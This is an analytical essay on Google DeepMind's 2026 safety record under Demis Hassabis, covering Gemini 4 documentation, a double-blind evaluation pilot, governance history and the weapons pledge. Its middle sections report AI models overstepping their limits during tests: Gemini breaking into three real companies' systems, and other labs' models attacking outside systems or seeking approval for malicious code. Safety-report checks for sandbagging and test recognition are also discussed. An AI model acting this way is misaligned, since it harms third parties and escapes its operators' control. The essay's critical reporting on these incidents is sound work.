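Hassabis's July essay is a fairer test of Google's recent behavior than a critic's checklist, because he chose the standards himself and published them 11 weeks before Argon. He wanted frontier labs to let outsiders test each model, to share it up to 30 days before release, and to publish a model card.

Google did well on the model card, publishing it on 13 October, the same day Kavukcuoglu opened Argon to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Dragan, who had signed the July letter on pacing, and Raluca Ada Popa explained the company's approach that day in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). Google's accompanying *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long, compared with six for the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

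Much of the safety report covers risks Hassabis says he fears. Google examined whether Argon cheats or oversteps its instructions, and considered whether it might recognize a test and deliberately do badly. It also looked for signs that AI was speeding up its own development, which is Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down. Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though it was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved. If that is right, Argon is less alarming than the systems Amodei described in September. But Google was assessing itself, and there may have been less acceleration to find at a lab that had spent months trying to catch up.

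Google also meets the standard for outside testing, with some reservations. Its reporting has separate sections on independent tests for chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and manipulation, but no matching section for its assessment of capability levels for loss of control. Outsiders may still have examined that risk, but independent testing would be most valuable there because people disagree most about loss of control. Google's outside testers also aren't embedded evaluators.

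Whether Google gave 30 days' notice is harder to judge. Google gave Argon first to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and took part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release, according to Mills. The public got the model 13 days later. Google did the same with Carbon, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its general release in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* after another 13 days. If the government received each model on the day Google announced it, officials had less than half of the 30 days that their process allows, though they may have received the models earlier. Hassabis set no minimum, so almost any amount of notice would meet his standard.

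The staged release is still the best evidence of restraint in Google's record. Giving defenders the model first lets them fix some software flaws before attackers have the same tool. Google calls its scheme for trusted partners the Fairwind Program. When Carbon launched, Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*. General access came 13 days later. That head start protects hospitals and power stations only a little, because defenders can find a flaw in an afternoon but the owners of such software often take months to install a fix.

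Google's own employees had access even earlier. On 30 September Tulsee Doshi, the head of Gemini products, told Axios that staff had been using Argon for weeks, many of them for "their hardest coding and research problems". Google's framework calls for a review of such internal use only after Google decides that a model has reached the relevant critical level.

Carbon's documentation looks less complete than Argon's. Carbon was not on Google DeepMind's list of model cards when the company updated the list on 5 November, a week after the first defenders were due to receive the model. Google may have added a card when it opened Carbon to the public on 10 November, as it did with Argon. Even so, the first outside users of both models would have started work before a card was public.

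### The double-blind pilot

Hassabis also wanted the standards body to use held-out tests. Google tried a version of this six weeks after his essay. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) compared the problem these tests address to a student seeing the exam questions in advance and getting a meaningless perfect score.

Testing a secret model with secret questions is difficult, because either the testers have to show the company their questions or the company has to hand over its model. In the pilot, Google put its model and the testers put their questions into a secure computing environment run with PySyft, a program from the nonprofit OpenMined. The software ran the questions on the model once the necessary approvals were in place. The testers got the results without seeing the model's weights, and Google didn't see the questions.

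AVERI, an auditing nonprofit founded by Brundage, ran the first evaluation, using unreleased questions from the benchmarking group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute then ran its own, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Double-blind testing contributes to the kind of oversight Hassabis has asked for. It removes one of the better excuses for refusing outside tests, since a company no longer has to choose between protecting its model and letting someone examine it. It could also help an international body whose members might not trust one another with the questions or the weights.

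The model in the pilot was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the smallest in its family and more than a year old. OpenMined calls it "frontier-class", but Google had released Gemini 3.7 Flash two weeks before the announcement, and Flash-Lite does not raise concerns about loss of human control. A small, cheap model was a sensible choice for a first trial. The method also suits a fixed list of questions better than the long tests that AI agents need, in which a tester watches the system and changes the task in response. Google could have used the method on a model more relevant to catastrophic risk when it released Argon five weeks later, but it does not appear to have announced a double-blind test of any Gemini 4 model.

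## Gemini's intrusions into real companies and the "warning shots" speech

Outside testing can itself do harm if the testers fail to contain the model. In May 2026, Gemini got into the systems of three real companies while Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities, was testing it. This was the first known case of Google's AI hacking anyone on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Google confirmed the intrusions on 18 September, six days after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace of development.

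### What Google confirmed

Irregular had given Gemini a standard exercise against a fictional company in a test environment. It had not intended the model to have internet access, but the model did. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini had mistaken the three companies' websites for part of the test and had stopped in each case when it recognized that the company was real.

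Google says the intrusions did no damage, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests*. Gemini reportedly didn't retrieve any information either (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Outsiders can't easily check these statements, because Google has not named the companies or the version of Gemini. Google may have good reasons to withhold the companies' names, but those reasons don't apply to the version number, and without it customers can't tell whether they use the same model.

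Adkins said that Google had made sure the three companies knew, and had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems weeks earlier. These changes were to the test, and Google does not appear to have announced any to Gemini. That fits Google's view of the cause. Adkins said that "in this case, the model acted appropriately," and Google called the episode "mistaken identity" and denied that it was misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge.

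Google is partly right, because people made the first mistake and a model that stops is much safer than one that carries on. But Gemini stopped only after it had got in. A client would expect a human security tester to check the target first, and would be unlikely to call a break-in at the wrong company appropriate because the tester left promptly. The fictional company happened to share its name with a real one, but in TechSpot's account that explains only one of the three intrusions. Google does not appear to have explained why the model took the other two companies for part of the exercise.

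Some coverage made the incident sound more dramatic than it was. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, wrote that Gemini "escaped its testing environment", which suggests that it overcame a barrier. According to Irregular, there was no barrier because somebody had left the internet connection open.

That shifts some of the concern about the incident from Gemini to the way it was tested. According to a source quoted in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so each side had its own idea of how the tests would run. The outside testers in Hassabis's July plan would need strict containment rules, which he doesn't discuss in his essay. Without them, more testing could lead to more accidents of this kind.

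### How Google's disclosure compares

Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had entered outside systems during tests. Irregular said the same fault caused those incidents, Google's and one at OpenAI, and told all four labs about it in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on 30 July and Meta did so in August. Google disclosed last, about seven weeks after Anthropic, as Constantin (2026) lays out in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. Google confirmed its intrusions only after the Wall Street Journal approached it.

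Google felt that the hacks did not require public disclosure because it didn't regard them as misalignment, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). This is a poor test for what to publish, because the company is judging its own model and has an interest in the answer. It would also exclude many incidents that other people could learn from. Airlines report near misses even when the pilots did nothing wrong, because the same situation could cause an accident on another flight.

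A company may sometimes have to keep a fault secret while repairing it, so that nobody else can exploit it. But Irregular said in September that it had finished its repairs weeks earlier, and the other labs had already disclosed that its tests had gone wrong. By then, Google's silence mainly kept the public from learning that Gemini was also involved.

Google also published less than Anthropic did. Anthropic found its first three cases by reviewing the records of its cybersecurity tests, as 刘 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *谷歌首席科学家警告：AI智能体攻击事件是“早期预警信号”*. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in which it judged that its models had behaved in a misaligned way by discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. Gemini may well have behaved better, since it reportedly stopped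 every time. But Google made its case in statements to journalists and doesn't appear to have published a similar analysis, so the public has to take its word.

Google told the affected companies, which mattered more to them than a public announcement. Its rivals were also at fault, as TechSpot points out that none of the labs publicly apologized. Still, Google's disclosure was slower than its rivals' and much less detailed than Anthropic's. Its safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro had followed the same pattern a year earlier.

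Early disclosure may also have drawn more scrutiny from regulators. In October the European Union's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about models that had broken into real systems during tests, according to 刘, who didn't mention a similar request to Google. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a lab's worldwide annual turnover for serious safety failings. The AI Office may have started with the worst incidents, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and one of Anthropic's models had tried to get a person to approve malicious code. But if the labs that volunteer the most information also attract the most questions, the others will volunteer less. Requiring every lab to report such incidents by a fixed deadline would solve this problem. The labs' planned Standards Authority is meant to cover incident reporting, but a lab could probably ignore its deadlines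 without penalty.

### The Dublin speech

Hassabis discussed the year's hacking incidents on 14 October at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin, the day after Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to the public. He called them "early warning shots", according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). He said the systems "aren't that powerful yet, so the incidents aren't that major". He added that future incidents could be major next year or in the next couple of years "if we don't do more work as an industry, as individual companies and governments".

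He blamed the change on agents. According to 刘, he said AI had entered the agent era over the past year, and that systems able to act by themselves were both more useful and more dangerous. He wanted the industry to borrow safety methods from biology and the nuclear sector, where people have long handled dangerous material. He also said the world would eventually need an international standards body, with a certification process that is "proportionate with the risks as we see it" and can change quickly. He had told Stebbings much the same in April, and the main addition was a year of incidents he could point to.

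No press report says that Hassabis mentioned Gemini's intrusions, which Google had confirmed less than four weeks before the speech, but the reports quote only a few sentences, so he may have. His "we" and "individual companies" certainly include Google. But 刘 listed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as background to the speech and left out Google's, so a reader of that article could easily conclude that Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, was warning about other companies' models.

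If he did leave Gemini out, he missed a good opportunity. A warning is more persuasive when the speaker admits that his own company has had the problem, and he could have explained what Google learned from it. He was also well placed to know about the intrusions, because Irregular notified the labs in late July, when he was still chief executive. It isn't public, though, who at Google heard the news or when he heard it.

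Hassabis's description is hard to reconcile with Adkins's. If Gemini acted appropriately, its intrusions were a warning about careless test setups, not about Gemini. If they were early warning shots of something much worse, Google should have told the public in July so that others could prepare. Hassabis may have been thinking mainly of more serious incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Even so, it is awkward for Google to treat an incident as too minor to announce while its most famous scientist presents the same type of incident as a sign of what is coming.

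His forecast was more specific than most of his warnings. He has refused to give a probability of catastrophe, but here he named a type of event and a rough deadline. By late 2028 people will be able to see whether AI agents have caused a major security incident. But he didn't define "major", and the forecast applies only if companies and governments do too little, so if nothing terrible happens, he can say that they listened. A month earlier, Amodei had warned of a much worse outcome from swarms of agents, with a shorter deadline.

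Hassabis's reassurance is less comforting than it sounds because he attributed the incidents' small scale to the systems' weakness, not to human control over them. Google is working hard to strengthen its systems, and two weeks after the speech it announced the stronger Gemini 4 Carbon. Each such release reduces the safety margin he described unless security improves at least as quickly.

Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, went further at the same summit. He called 2026 a "sobering year" and said that the industry had to get over its allergy to regulation, according to The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026). He asked for new laws and for "safety brakes", which would let people shut off or slow down an AI system, especially one that controls critical infrastructure. These brakes would deal with loss of control more directly than the certification Hassabis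 asked for, which he stressed should leave room for innovation.

### Do the incidents bear out his warnings?

Hassabis has long named loss of control as one of his two main worries about AI, and has linked it to autonomy. The Gemini incidents were not loss of control in the full sense. The model stopped by itself, and nothing suggests it would have resisted being shut down. It also had no apparent aim beyond its task. Google says the model was trying to complete the exercise and wasn't looking for victims.

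But loss of control doesn't require a malicious model, and this was a small example of a system going beyond what its operators intended. The intrusions happened in May and Irregular notified the labs in late July, so Google probably learned of them about two months later. If Gemini had carried on, Google could not have corrected it during that time. Irregular might have been able to, but it is not clear when its staff noticed.

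"Mistaken identity" is therefore only partly reassuring. A model that mistakes a real system for a simulated one may do things it would otherwise refuse to do, because nobody gets hurt in a simulation. The consequences were minor when the system was a company's website, but they could be terrible if a much more capable model made the same mistake about a power grid. Developers rely heavily on artificial tests to find out what models will do, so models will often have good grounds for treating their surroundings as fake.

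A fault in one company's tests accidentally made it possible for models from four competing labs to enter real systems, and at least one model from each lab did so. Because the incidents share a cause, they are closer to one failure of containment than to four. But the involvement of models from all four labs suggests that the behavior is not peculiar to one lab's training methods.

Nobody can work out from public information how often Gemini behaves this way, because Google has not said how many runs of the exercise there were. Three intrusions would be a rate of 10% in 30 runs, but 0.1% in 3,000. Even the right figure would apply only to a model told to hack, and would be very little help in predicting how an assistant would behave when asked to book a flight.

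Gemini used basic techniques, according to Sabin, and reportedly took nothing. A disaster on the scale of a pandemic would require a far more capable system that kept going, and people who failed to stop it. The incidents are evidence that containment can fail and that labs may not notice quickly. They are little evidence about whether a future model would resist correction, which is the main disagreement between people who expect extinction and people who don't. Someone who put the risk at 1% before September had little reason to raise it to 20% because of Gemini, but good reason to trust the labs' safeguards less.

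Hassabis's other worry, misuse, got stronger support a month after the speech. On 16 November Google's Threat Intelligence Group announced that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", as Matthews (2026) reported in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*. The group had found criminals using AI systems that could carry out parts of an attack without a person directing each step. One was on a server that also held data stolen from victims, and attackers had used another against organizations including American aerospace companies. These attacks were deliberate, unlike the accidental Gemini intrusions. John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said that most attackers were not using groundbreaking methods but going after known weaknesses that nobody had fixed, "just with much greater speed and scale".

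Google was much more open about the criminals than about itself. It named three of their AI tools and described the kinds of organizations they had targeted, so that defenders could prepare. Google still has not said which Gemini model entered the three companies' systems in May.

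## How much control the speakers have over deployment

None of the three speakers, Hassabis, Legg and Ibrahim, has the final say over what Google releases. Hassabis came closest as chief executive of Google DeepMind, but he answered to Pichai. DeepMind's founders anticipated this problem when they sold the company, and they spent years trying to get a binding say over how Google used their technology.

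### The conditions of the 2014 sale

Google paid around $650 million for DeepMind, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (2026). Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he recalled knowing that he was in some ways underselling DeepMind, but he wanted Google's enormous computing power because he thought it would get him to AGI sooner.

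He also obtained two conditions: Google would never use DeepMind's AI for military or weapons purposes, and it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology.

The ethics board achieved very little. Google never published its membership, and in January 2017 the Guardian was still asking what had happened to it. It reportedly met only once, in 2015, with Elon Musk present. The sale was meant to keep powerful AI in careful hands, but it made Musk afraid of a Google monopoly. That fear was part of why he co-founded OpenAI, now Google's main rival, in December 2015.

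Such conditions were always going to be hard to enforce. Perrigo points out that only a few giant companies own the computers that AGI requires, which gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit. A founder who quits over a broken promise loses access to the company's computers.

### The bid for a separate legal status

DeepMind's leaders then sought legal independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over becoming a company without shareholders, a structure that British nonprofits sometimes use. Alphabet would have continued to fund DeepMind and received an exclusive license to its technology. In return, Alphabet would have had to accept certain ethical limits, such as not using the technology for weapons or surveillance. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control such powerful AI.

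Google ended the talks in April 2021. Hassabis told his staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

Google's refusal is understandable. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Google would have kept covering such losses for a lab it could no longer direct. But this was the founders' last known attempt to get a veto that Google could not take back, and any control they have had since then depends on Google's goodwill.

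### What the 2023 merger changed

The merger with Google Brain gave Hassabis more power but less independence. He told Fortune that even Google didn't have enough computing power for two frontier projects, so it had to combine them. After the merger he ran Gemini, so he had far more influence over what the public could use than he'd had at the old DeepMind, which released few products.

Hassabis's lab now existed largely to supply Google's products. He called it the "engine room" of Google and compared it to a nuclear power plant plugged into the rest of the company. He was "very proud" of getting a "shipping culture" going, by which he meant taking calculated risks and releasing things fast, while staying thoughtful and rigorous. In 2022 he had advised against moving fast and breaking things. He would presumably say that he now moves fast but still tries not to break things.

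Some people who worked with him told Reuters that he often put science ahead of making money for Google, and that he opposed efforts that might have brought in revenue or improved its place in the AI race. His allies disputed this. If the claim is true, he could resist commercial pressure when he cared enough, though the complaint is that he protected research, not that he held back dangerous models.

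Legg and Ibrahim have had narrower roles in safety decisions. When Google DeepMind published its AGI safety paper in April 2025, it described an AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, that recommends safety measures. Making recommendations does not give the council a veto. Ibrahim, who was then chief operating officer and has since changed jobs, co-chaired a second council that checked projects against Google's AI principles.

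### The weapons pledge

The ban on military use is the best test of how well DeepMind's conditions have lasted, because it was specific and outsiders can see what happened to it.

In 2018 Google made a similar promise for the whole company, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI. Its new AI Principles ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms. They restricted less military work than the 2014 ban did, since Google said it would keep working with the military in areas like cybersecurity and training. They were also only a company policy, which Google could rewrite without DeepMind's consent.

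Google removed the list of forbidden uses from its AI principles on 4 February 2025, the day it published the second version of its Frontier Safety Framework. Under the new principles, Google would instead ask whether a project's likely benefits substantially outweighed its foreseeable risks, and would respect international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika signed the blog post that introduced the change. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security. One of the rules removed was much like the one Hassabis had demanded in 2014.

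Defending the change two months later, he told Perrigo that the world had become more dangerous. He also said "Nothing's changed about our principles", arguing that Google had always weighed benefits against harm. That second claim is hard to accept, because a weighing test permits any weapon that Google decides would do more good than harm, and the ban existed to rule out such weapons.

His better argument was that armies can already download open models like Llama and DeepSeek's, so Google does little to keep such models from them by refusing to sell a comparable one. He named cyber defense and biosecurity as work that only Google could do, and said the company had a "moral duty" to help.

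A year later, Google's military work extended well beyond those two fields. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). The contract contains some restrictions, but Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly dismissed them as "meaningless weasel words". Google also remains part of Project Nimbus, a roughly $1.2 billion cloud-computing agreement that it and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021.

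More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking for the Pentagon deal to be reconsidered. They addressed it to Pichai, not Hassabis, which suggests they thought Pichai was the one who could change it. Hassabis's role in the deal isn't public. In May a group of London staff began trying to form a union, the first formal attempt at any frontier lab. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

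Anthropic's experience shows that a lab could refuse. It kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labeling it a supply-chain risk and ordering the military to stop using its products. The penalty was serious but didn't ruin the company, which was preparing a giant share sale a few months later. Anthropic's refusal didn't deprive the Pentagon of AI either, since OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon all signed deals like Google's. A refusal by Google might have achieved just as little on its own. Still, the 2014 condition concerned what DeepMind's technology would do, regardless of whether armies could find another supplier.

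### The reshuffle of August 2026

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive. Pichai made Kavukcuoglu "responsible for all aspects of model development", as well as research and the Gemini app teams, according to ANI's *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026). Hassabis continued to run Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. A spokesperson told Reuters that he would work on research and strategy for the effects of AGI on society and have few direct reports.

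Hassabis presented the move as his own decision. He told staff that AGI was "close at hand" and that he wanted "time and space to focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long been discussing such a role. Their account is believable because Hassabis had spoken in April of a "gnawing feeling" that getting AGI "safely over the line" mattered much more than the commercial race, as Fortune reported.

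The press reported less flattering reasons for the change: Gemini 3.5 Pro was late, Google had fallen behind in AI coding, and well-known researchers were leaving. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One of them said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for a while. Senior leaders at Google Cloud welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment, and a source told Reuters that it would probably make Gemini more product-oriented.

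Google denied that power was moving to California, said the lab would keep its own leadership and research autonomy, and didn't attribute the change to the delays. Nolan's account relies on a handful of unnamed employees, and unhappy people are more likely to talk to reporters. But the lab no longer has a chief executive, and that part of the account doesn't depend on them. The two explanations are also compatible, since a chief executive tired of running a product race and a company that wanted someone keener to run it could easily have agreed on the change.

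Hassabis's new title, chair of Google DeepMind, probably gives him less power than it suggests. The chair of an independent company leads a board that can dismiss the chief executive, but Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and nothing public suggests that its chair can overrule Kavukcuoglu or Pichai, or block a launch. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are above Pichai and together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes. Brin has been working on Gemini himself.

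### What this means for his later remarks

In his first message to staff as head of the lab, Kavukcuoglu promised to keep building AI responsibly. He also wrote that "we must operate with absolute intention and velocity", Axios reported. Less than six weeks later, Hassabis endorsed a slower pace. Kavukcuoglu's statements are a better guide to Google's next release than Hassabis's.

The endorsement and the October speech in Dublin are therefore weak evidence of what Google will do. They may be slightly better evidence of what Hassabis believes, because he no longer has to defend a release schedule. But he is still Alphabet's chief scientist, and he can now recommend a slowdown without having to carry it out.

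Hassabis may also have had less control over Gemini than his title implied when he made some of his earlier remarks, including the July essay he signed as chief executive. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had already been more formally involved than Hassabis in recent model releases.

### Does it help to have a cautious person inside?

Hassabis defends his career by arguing that AGI is coming anyway, so it's better for people who take the danger seriously to be among those building it. If he had resigned in 2014, 2021 or 2025, Google would have hired someone else, very possibly someone who worried less. At Google, he can argue for safety research, extra tests and delayed launches, and he knows what the newest models can do. Governments and rivals also listen to him because of where he works. Hinton left Google to speak freely and has probably done more than Hassabis has to make the public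 take extinction seriously. But Hinton had no lab to commit to an agreement, while Hassabis's July proposal led Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to start planning a shared standards body.

The argument depends on how much an insider intensifies the race as well as how much he reduces the risk from his own lab. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Google's lab adds 2 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe under an ordinary manager and 1 point under a careful one. Suppose also that the careful manager's talent makes the lab a much stronger competitor, and that its rivals cut corners in response, adding another 1.5 points. The total would then be 2.5 points, half a point more than if the ordinary manager ran the lab. This is plausible, since Gemini 3, released under Hassabis, prompted OpenAI's code red.

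Critics also argue that his influence has faded at each step. They are right about his formal safeguards, since the ethics board came to nothing, the legal status never arrived, and the weapons ban is gone. They are less accurate about his personal authority, which grew a great deal in 2023 and shrank in 2026. But Google could take that authority away by reorganizing.

Alex Turner's experience suggests that less famous insiders have little influence. He spent more than two years on DeepMind's AI safety team and months arguing internally against the Pentagon deal, and he tried to enlist Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. His efforts failed, and he resigned in June, Nolan reports. Dean left in August to start a public benefit corporation, where, he said, he might make decisions that were not in its purest financial interests. An insider's strongest leverage is often the threat to leave, but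 Hassabis does not appear to have publicly made that threat over either the weapons pledge or the Pentagon deal.

If Hassabis had been restraining Google, the company would probably have become less careful after he stepped back in the reshuffle. Its record since then is mixed, because it documented Argon thoroughly but Carbon less completely. It's also too early to tell, since Google built much of Gemini 4 and wrote its safety rules while he was in charge.

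Mallaby's biography of Hassabis draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, his collaborators and his critics, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*. This unusual access may have made Mallaby more sympathetic to Hassabis, but he still concludes that competition has swept aside the people, systems and personal commitments that were meant to keep AI safe, according to RealClearBooks' *The Oppenheimer of AI* (2026).

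By September 2026 Mallaby was calling for urgent government regulation, in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026). Hassabis also wants governments involved, and his career is a good argument for it. He had the most bargaining power he would ever have when he negotiated with Google before selling DeepMind, and he still didn't get a safeguard that lasted.
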